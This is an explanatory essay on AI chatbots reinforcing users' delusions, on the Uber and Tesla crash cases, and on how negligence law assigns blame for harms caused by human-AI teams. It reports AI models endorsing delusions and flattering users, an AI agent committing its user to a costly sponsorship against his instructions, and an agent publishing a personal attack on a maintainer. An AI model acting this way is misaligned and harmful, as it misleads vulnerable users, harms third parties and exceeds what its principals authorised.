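None of this shows that the chatbots caused the delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films and new technology into their delusions. Clinical cases also often have other possible causes. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) had a drug-induced manic episode, and the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested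 that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever and a racing heart after a week without sleep.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people to try to separate users' influence on the chatbot from its influence on them. A statistical model that let the chatbot's delusional messages affect the user's later messages fitted much better than one that did not. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out.

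This is the best evidence so far of a loop in real conversations, but it shows only that one side's messages help predict the other's. A user who stopped sleeping could write more delusional messages and get more delusional replies, even if the replies had no effect on him. An experiment that encouraged some people's delusions would settle the matter, but it would be unethical. The logs also came mainly from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, so they cannot show how common such harm is. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) accordingly treats both "AI-induced psychosis" and the feedback loop behind it as hypotheses.

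### Have developers fixed it?

OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become too supportive in a disingenuous way. That August, according to Moore and colleagues, the company described changes that would make ChatGPT refer people to crisis services and send conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to hurt someone. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. These measures deal mostly with emergencies and young users, and would do little about a chatbot that selects facts to please its user.

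The models have also changed. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and asked newer models to write replies at the same points. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 86.2 percent of the original replies and 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's.

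The improvement is real but smaller than those two figures suggest. The researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and GPT-4o scored only 50.3 percent when they ran it again, so the fairer comparison is between 50.3 and 15.6 percent. Progress has also been uneven. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 percent, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70. Models still do worse in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

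The fix may also make a chatbot less popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13 percent more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could undo the fix without noticing.

Making chatbots less friendly may not be the most important fix. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) distinguishes comforting a user from accepting the user's premises without challenge. Both were associated with less safe replies later on, but only the association for accepting premises differed between delusional conversations and those about distress alone. This finding is correlational, but it fits the model, in which the harm comes from what the chatbot leaves out.

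*DelusionEval* scored each new reply and then returned to the original conversation, so no user answered the improved chatbot. It measures how the newer models respond to someone who is already deluded. Finding out whether fewer people now become deluded would require data on ordinary users over months, which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues have asked the companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

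## Do real accidents fit the description, and who is blamed?

A simulated user can be blameless because a researcher programs her to reason perfectly. Real accidents involve people with phones, employers and deadlines, and a careful investigator can usually find something that one of them should have done differently. An accident is faultless only if there is nothing of that kind to find. Otherwise, a careless party was outside the human-AI team, someone was careless but nobody can prove it, or several people were each slightly careless.

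### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system and was running the test, so it was both developer and deployer. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

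The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, with plenty of room to stop. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions every time it reclassified the object.

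| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
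| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it deliberately made the software wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software didn't signal to the operator that this pause had begun. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact.

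A rough calculation suggests that if the car had braked fully when the pause began, it would have avoided Herzberg or hit her much more slowly. It was then about 22 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 21 metres to stop at the deceleration that Tempe's police thought it could achieve on that road. But Uber had also limited how sharply the software could brake, and within those limits the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

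Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, but drivers in takeover experiments need an average of 2.7 seconds to respond.

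The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber made that last choice because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The NTSB objected that Uber had removed one safeguard without fully replacing it. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking system active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

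The crash is a clear example of mutual over-reliance, since Uber's software depended on the operator, Vasquez, to handle emergencies while she relied on it to watch the road. But it is a poor example of a non-negligent accident. Vasquez ignored her instructions to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down. Uber put an experimental car on public roads with one person to catch its errors and seldom checked whether she was doing so.

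Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (KTNV, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

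### A dropped phone in Key Largo

George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 in a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. While on hold with an airline, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

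McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He told the jury that he knew he was responsible for driving but had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, Insurance Journal reported. "In that case, I do feel like it failed me," he said.

McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury could find Autopilot's design defective in two ways. Drivers could switch it on where it wasn't meant to work, including on roads with stop signs, though the instructions warned against this. It also arguably did too little to make sure they were paying attention. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive.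 McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called this speculation.

In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal.

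Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." Several business groups develop this argument in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say the jury faulted Tesla for leaving out three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They argue that none of these was customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge available when it was made. They add that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

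The last argument works well against the braking feature, because a jury that has just heard about a death may underestimate the crashes that the feature would have caused. It works less well against a longer lockout, which would have needed no new sensor because the car was already counting the strikeouts.

The victims' lawyers reply that Autopilot encouraged complacency and that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, exaggerated what it could do. Their strongest evidence may be Tesla's advertising. Marquette's account describes a 2016 video, which Tesla had staged, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons".

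The punitive damages are a separate dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. In July 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

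A product can be found defective even if its maker was not careless. But the jurors added $200 million as punishment, so they evidently thought Tesla had done something worse than make an honest mistake. Even if Tesla wins its appeal, McGee will still be at fault for driving through a stop sign at 62 mph while looking for his phone.

### A sponsorship in Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos or, failing that, coffee with people he wanted to meet. While he slept, the agent found and messaged people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says the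 agreement went against his original instructions.

Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend. The harm was at most a few thousand euros, and possibly less, since he might have had to pay to attend anyway. Nobody was hurt, and any legal dispute would probably have been about whether the agent could commit him to a contract.

The case is still useful because the agent did what people buy such agents to do. It pursued a goal overnight, without asking for help, and succeeded. But it did not leave one decision to the person who would have to pay. Yao argues that the crucial issue is whether a large payment was ever part of the plan Heyneman shared with the agent, or only a route the agent chose without showing him. "Get me a speaking slot" could be read either way, because speakers pay at some events.

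Either Heyneman or Shortwave, the startup that makes Tasklet, the product his agent ran on, could have been careless. Heyneman let the agent negotiate in his name while he was asleep. Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, recommended a simple precaution to the newspaper, which was to let the agent draft as many emails as it wants but not send any without checking with the user. Heyneman looks careless if Tasklet offered that setting and he turned it off, but Shortwave does if the setting didn't exist or was hard to find. The newspaper's report doesn't say which of these happened, and it doesn't give the exact wording of Heyneman's request.

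Yao would settle such cases with the log of the interaction, which should show where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. He also proposes a duty on developers to build agents that check their constraints, confirm important steps with the user and keep records good enough for an investigation. An agent that had to confirm any payment above, say, 100 francs would have woken Heyneman or waited until morning. Such a rule is so little trouble that leaving it out would be hard to defend now that the Davos story is public.

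According to Yao, a volunteer who maintains a software project reported that an AI agent published a personal attack on him in February 2026 after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write code, respond to other people and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. The operator seems easier to criticise here, but no court has tested this account.

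### How often was someone careless?

None of the accidents at Warsaw airport, Shell's Moerdijk plant, Tempe and Key Largo is a clear example of an accident without negligence. Close investigation found somebody to criticise in each case, including at least one person or firm outside the cockpit, control room or car. Courts have reached a similar result with chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge found that they had abandoned their duty to check the citations and kept defending them after others questioned them.

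These four cases don't show that faultless accidents are rare. If half of all accidents involving people and automation were faultless, four chosen at random would still all involve a careless party one time in sixteen. These four are also far from a random sample, because lawyers take on cases in which they expect to prove something, and agencies like the NTSB choose accidents that may teach a lesson. A misread scan that nobody could have caught is unlikely to lead to a trial or a public report, and the patient may never learn that software was involved.

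Incident databases have sampling problems too. Nguyen and colleagues mention two, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and say that databases and academic studies have documented hundreds of incidents. But these incidents vary widely, including faked voices, hate speech and copyright disputes, and many involve someone using AI to do harm on purpose. The databases also include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Nobody can use them to calculate how often things go wrong, because nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without trouble. And a short description of what went wrong seldom shows whether everyone took reasonable care.

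Even a complete list of accidents can leave open whether any of them fit the description. The NTSB obtained Uber's records of all 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent post in a cycle lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane and steered into a parked car.

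The test car and its operator could be faultless in that last accident, though the oncoming driver was not. The list doesn't show whether the software contributed to the 25 rear-end crashes. Normally the driver behind is at fault for following too closely. But if the software braked in places where human drivers wouldn't, some of the crashes may have come from the combination of a cautious car and an ordinary driver.

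Hindsight, by contrast, makes investigators more likely to find fault. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and could brake hard to soften a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. These changes look obvious now. Before the crash, Uber could have cited weak evidence that its cars were safe. They had driven this route about 50,000 times, and no pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch of road in ten years. But 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to about 560,000 miles, and American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for each road death. Still, a manager in early 2018 had not yet seen a fatal crash that revealed which of many possible problems to fix.

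One way to correct for this is to ask what information a firm already had before the crash. Uber had video of its operators and seldom looked at it. McGee's car had recorded 22 strikeouts before the day of the crash. Neither fact depends on knowing the outcome. The criticism that Uber should have foreseen exactly how its software would lose track of a woman with a bicycle relies much more on hindsight, although any company testing cars in a city should expect people to cross away from crosswalks.

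Missing records can skew blame in either direction. Vasquez told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Without the streaming company's records and the camera inside the car, she might have passed for a careful operator whose software had failed. The outside camera's video was also misleading, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, and a viewer could conclude that no driver would have had time to react. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests.

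Companies usually hold the records that matter most. Electrek, a news site that has been critical of Tesla over the *Benavides* case, accuses the company of misleading the victims and the authorities to avoid handing over crash data. Settlements can also keep evidence from becoming public. Tesla has settled several lawsuits over deaths involving Autopilot. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Tesla had settled another, over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023. The terms are confidential, and no jury will decide whether the driver, Tesla or both were careless.

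NTSB reports contain some of the best evidence on American accidents, but the agency doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars anyone from using the reports in a lawsuit for damages. A victim's lawyer has to establish the same facts again, using the company's records and hired experts.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the force. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails. The operator is the person closest to the accident and often the only one whose actions are easy to picture. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little real control.

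Vasquez is an obvious candidate for blame, since she was the one the state prosecuted and the NTSB named her conduct as the probable cause, listing Uber's failings as contributing factors. The human-factors site Visual Expert finds this ranking surprising because so much of the NTSB's own analysis concerned Uber. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt also seemed to rank the causes differently. He called the actions of the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

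But Vasquez was also at fault. The NTSB calls long spells of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which develops when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. That explains why someone's eyes might wander after 73 trips around the same loop, but it is a weaker excuse for putting on a television show. It is still fair to complain that the blame was disproportionate, because Uber made the job monotonous, removed the colleague who might have noticed the distraction, and did not check whether Vasquez was paying attention, yet only Vasquez ended up with a criminal record.

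The NTSB's report is also less one-sided than its statement of probable cause. All six of its recommendations went to organisations, including Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road safety agency, and none went to operators. The recommendations better indicate whom the NTSB expected to prevent the next crash than the statement of probable cause does.

Key Largo doesn't fit Elish's description nearly as well. The jury gave the driver most of the responsibility but made the manufacturer pay a very large sum. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. The victims in Key Largo were innocent bystanders, which may have made the jurors more willing to look beyond the driver. A Texas case may again test whether jurors will do so. A Model 3 crashed into a family's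 home and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Experiments on blame don't agree either. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Awad and others in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes. They also cite work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In a third study, people held both users and developers responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Whether the nearest human is blamed seems to depend on what happened and what the researchers ask.

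### Where does the machine's share go?

Real verdicts cannot show how much blame jurors want to put on an AI system, because the verdict form has no line for it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which 199 mock jurors each judged two of four stories, producing 398 records. In one story, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server after the victim, who manages the server, has ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the manuscript leaks. In a third, someone fakes a kidnapping using a cloned voice, and in the fourth, a diet plan harms a man with kidney problems.

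At first, 36 percent of jurors blamed the AI in at least one of their two stories. Some did so in only one, so jurors assigned the AI some of the fault in only 25 percent of the records. They did this much more often for the leaked manuscript (40 percent) and the lost data (37 percent) than for the kidnapping (16 percent) and the diet (10 percent). Nguyen and colleagues had written only the first two stories so that the deployer helped to cause the harm.

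Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the manuscript the same way at first, with 15 percent assigned to the AI. When they had to divide it again without the AI, they disagreed about what to do with that 15 percent.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
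| Second division, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C shifted blame from the deployer to the author and the editor. Suppose the author lost $100,000, each party owes only its own share, and the editor has no money. The author would collect $55,000 under juror A's division, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's.

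These three also show why the researchers report such a wide range. If the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, both B and C shifted blame to the wrong people, as did 73 percent of the records that blamed the AI. If spreading the AI's share proportionally is acceptable, only C did, and the figure falls to 27 percent. The choice between these rules is moral and legal, and can't be made from the data. A lawyer who thinks of the AI as the deployer's product or employee will prefer the higher figure. However, when a defendant can't pay, American courts often divide that defendant's share proportionally among the others, which favours the lower figure.

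The experiment has some weaknesses. Every juror learned that an AI cannot bear fault, so there was no comparison group that answered twice without being told this, and some of the movement may be people changing their minds at random. The researchers ignored very small changes, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the two stories where the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, giving the AI's share to the user may be reasonable. The jurors were recruited online, read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas a real jury hears evidence for days or weeks and has to deliberate together to reach a verdict.

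The last part of the experiment tested whether jurors change their findings when they learn how those findings affect compensation. Some American rules set a sharp threshold, such as denying compensation to a victim who bears half the fault or more. A sympathetic juror might therefore lower the victim's share to 49 percent. One juror did so after writing that the victim bore the most fault. But only 10 of 258 records crossed such a threshold after jurors learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 where they learned only about rules without one. The average shift towards the victim was only about four percentage points.

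Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to businesses and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under juror C's division, the author could then collect $75,000 from a careless deployer instead of $30,000. The rule would not restore the $15,000 she lost when juror C raised her share of the blame from 10 to 25 percent. In 23 of the 97 records in which the AI was blamed, the extra blame went to the victim alone, so the proposal would not help those victims.

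## Does negligence law miss these harms?

A jury can divide fault only if someone has fallen below the standard of care. American judges often explain that standard with a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A tug's crew had mishandled a barge's mooring lines, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank because its attendant was ashore and nobody noticed the leak. Hand asked whether the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard. He compared the burden of that precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under his test, omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

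Suppose a hospital could have a second radiologist read every scan that the first radiologist and an AI tool have both called clear. This would cost £20 a scan and catch one missed tumour in every 10,000 scans. If a missed tumour does £100,000 of harm, the second reading prevents an average of £10 of harm per scan, so the hospital can leave it out without being negligent. Over 100,000 scans, ten patients will have tumours that a second reading would have caught. Because nobody was negligent, those patients bear the £1 million loss themselves. If better software cut the cost of a second reading to £5, leaving it out would become negligent.

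Hand's test leaves some losses uncompensated by design. Courts seldom have precise figures for the test, and Htin doubts that they can find them for AI. If a tool detects patterns no clinician can see, the burden of checking its output is practically infinite. Judges who cannot estimate the burden may infer from the accident itself that somebody left out a precaution.

### Precautions that pay only together

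A human-AI team may need two precautions that do little unless both are in place. Suppose the developer of a diagnostic tool could make it flag scans unlike those it was trained on, and the clinician could write down her own reading before looking at the tool's. She has time to do this for only one scan in ten, so she needs the flags to know which scans to choose. But if she doesn't record her own reading first, a flag only gives her reason to doubt an answer she has already seen.

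Each precaution costs £8,000 a year. Either alone prevents £5,000 of harm a year, but together they prevent £25,000. The table is based on an assumed expected harm of £30,000 with neither precaution.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Clinician's only | £8,000 | £25,000 | £33,000 |
| Developer's only | £8,000 | £25,000 | £33,000 |
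| Both | £16,000 | £5,000 | £21,000 |

Suppose neither has acted, and a court takes the developer's conduct as given when it judges the clinician. Acting would have cost her £8,000 and prevented only £5,000 of harm, so she was not negligent. By the same reasoning, the developer was not negligent either. Neither is liable, although together they could have saved a net £9,000 a year.

This result depends on comparing each party's precaution with what the other actually did. Once the developer has added the flags, the clinician's own reading prevents another £20,000 of harm, and skipping it is plainly negligent. When economists such as Steven Shavell model accidents that two parties can help prevent, they usually assume that courts look for the best combination of precautions and expect each party to do its share. A court that did this would find both the clinician and the developer negligent.

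In practice, courts may not get that far. An injured patient usually claims that a particular defendant failed to take a particular precaution, and the defendant answers that it would have made little difference. To rebut this, the patient's lawyer would have to know about a second precaution and show what the two would have achieved together.

The patient's claim is stronger because the developer builds the tool first. The developer can expect a reasonable clinician to use the flags, so a court could count the full £25,000 as a benefit of adding them. The claim is stronger still if a hospital employs the clinician and chooses the tool, because the hospital can ask the developer for flags and give the clinician time to write down her readings. A court can then apply Hand's test to the hospital alone, which could have prevented £25,000 of harm for £16,000. Negligence law is more likely to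 miss a harm when nobody can arrange both precautions, as when someone uses a chatbot at home.

Causation can still be an obstacle. Most of the harm in the example falls on patients who would have been saved only if both the developer and the clinician had taken their precautions. Such a patient cannot show that she would have escaped harm if the developer had taken its precaution, because the clinician's omission would still have harmed her. The clinician can make the same argument about the developer's omission. American courts settled a similar problem long ago by holding that when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each fire counts as a cause. There is less agreement among lawyers about how to treat two omissions.

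### Can a user be careful with a tool she cannot check?

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2020) makes a broader argument for a gap in negligence law. A court can find someone negligent only if more care would have prevented the harm. Selbst contrasts tools that copy a human ability with tools meant to exceed it. Anyone can see when a car has failed to recognise a bus. But if a tool reports a rare disease that the doctor's own examination did not suggest, she may have no reasonable basis for accepting or rejecting the report. If a tool recommends a personalised treatment and the patient dies, his death does not show that the recommendation was wrong, because he might have died under any other treatment.

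Selbst concludes that the important decision is whether to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot call the doctor negligent for missing an error that no human could detect, since this would in effect be strict liability. Suppose a tool cuts the number of patients whom a hospital misdiagnoses each year from 20 to ten. Eight of the original 20 could have proved that a doctor was careless, but only one of the ten can. Patients as a group are much safer, but a misdiagnosed patient's chance of compensation falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

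Selbst's other main argument is about attention. When a partly automated car hands back control in an emergency, a court could expect the driver to have been extraordinarily alert, or only as alert as an ordinary person can be. The stricter standard would discourage people from using such cars, and the more lenient one would leave more victims uncompensated. Courts already hold people liable for momentary lapses that nobody can avoid forever, which the legal scholar Mark Grady describes as a pocket of strict liability within negligence law. Selbst thinks such lapses could become the main cause of accidents in partly automated cars, in which case strict liability would become the norm in those accidents.

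Htin starts from the same human limits but worries that the user will be blamed for a badly designed job, whereas on Selbst's account the victim goes uncompensated because the user was not negligent. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. A regulator who makes a person responsible for supervising such a machine is asking for something people cannot reliably do, so the supervisor will eventually breach the duty. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how much attention courts expect of people.

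If the user was not negligent, the victim cannot hold the user's employer vicariously liable either, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. The victim may also struggle to recover damages from the developer. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that several features of current law, including contracts that limit liability, distance the makers of AI products from the harm and make victims less likely to recover.

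Courts usually adapt to a new technology as people learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems' errors secret, the systems depend heavily on context, and the technology changes fast. But he also describes some encouraging research. A model that predicted pneumonia deaths had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital's records, probably because those patients sought help early and received emergency treatment. The researchers had built the model to be interpretable, so they could see what it had learned, and a doctor who saw this pattern would know not to send asthma patients home. In another study, staff at Duke University's hospitals gradually developed an intuition for an AI system that detects sepsis.

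Like the Law Commission, Selbst accepts that some injuries already go without a remedy. In his view, negligence law fails only if such injuries become so common that society wants AI users held to account. Nobody has counted these injuries, so his argument shows how a large gap could arise but not that one exists.

### Suing whoever put the team together

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is and that existing law needs only refinement. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so unpredictable errors do not rule out negligence. For example, anyone who uses a diagnostic tool can foresee a wrong diagnosis.

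Selbst agrees with this for single-purpose tools. He calls undetectable errors a foreseeability problem only in a practical sense, because the user cannot tell which of the tool's answers will do harm. But he expected the general kind of harm to become harder to foresee if AI systems took on many different tasks, as agents now do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about such agents, argues that a developer should not escape liability just because its system injured someone in a novel or obscure way.

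Herbosch and Selbst differ more over how a court can treat the decision to use AI. Selbst concentrates on the user, who often had no say in that decision. Herbosch would examine whether a hospital that decided to use AI chose a suitable system, supervised it properly and had good reason to keep relying on it. He thinks it is generally more careful to choose a system that can explain its output.

A patient could therefore argue that the hospital bought an opaque tool when a comparable one gave reasons clinicians could check, as well as complaining about rushed staff or the lack of a joint activity test.

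Being able to sue the hospital answers much of the argument that negligence law misses these harms, because the hospital may have been at fault for not arranging a precaution that the clinician and the developer could each reasonably omit. But it does not help a patient whose hospital chose well, tested the clinician and the AI together, and left out only precautions that cost too much. Herbosch accepts this outcome, noting that the law does not expect doctors to save every patient. He would even relax the standard slightly for people who supervise repetitive tasks, because nobody can concentrate on them indefinitely. That is fair to the supervisor, but more victims would then have to prove that the hospital or the developer was careless.

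Herbosch also notes that failing to use AI can be negligent where it performs better than people. Patients harmed by a doctor's refusal to use a good tool would then gain a claim, which partly offsets the claims that others lose.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. A court would not have to decide what the developer should have foreseen, and the standard would rise as AI improved.

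Negligence law could still miss a clinician and a tool that work badly together. The clinician misread 62 scans in 1,000 alone and the tool misread 59, an average of 60.5, so the tool passes. Together they misread 69, but those errors would count against the tool only if a court attributed them to it.

### Making the team explain itself

A victim may not know which member of a team was careless. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (Supreme Court of California, 1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court allowed him to rely on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone. It applied the doctrine to everyone who had been in charge of him and left them to explain what had happened. At a second trial,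 staff testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, but the judge still found against them.

A patient harmed by a human-AI team is in a similar position, since the clinician, the hospital and the developer know far more about what happened than she does. Applying *Ybarra* to them would give each a strong reason to produce records. But some American courts have been reluctant to extend the decision far beyond unconscious patients, and the rule can make a careful person pay for a colleague's mistake.

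Res ipsa loquitur also works only for accidents that usually result from negligence. A healthy shoulder is not normally injured during an appendix operation unless someone is careless, but radiologists sometimes miss tumours even when they take proper care. If only 20 of every 100 accidents of some kind involve negligence, a jury that infers it every time will be wrong in the other 80. The doctrine is therefore least useful for the harms considered here, which occur even though everyone was careful.

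In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes adapting this kind of reasoning to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. He wants courts to add a "malfunction doctrine" to negligence law. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide or confirming the delusions of someone evidently psychotic, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it took care.

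Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. Courts could look for behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or for behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Expert witnesses are hard to find because many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Either definition would spare victims much of that difficulty.

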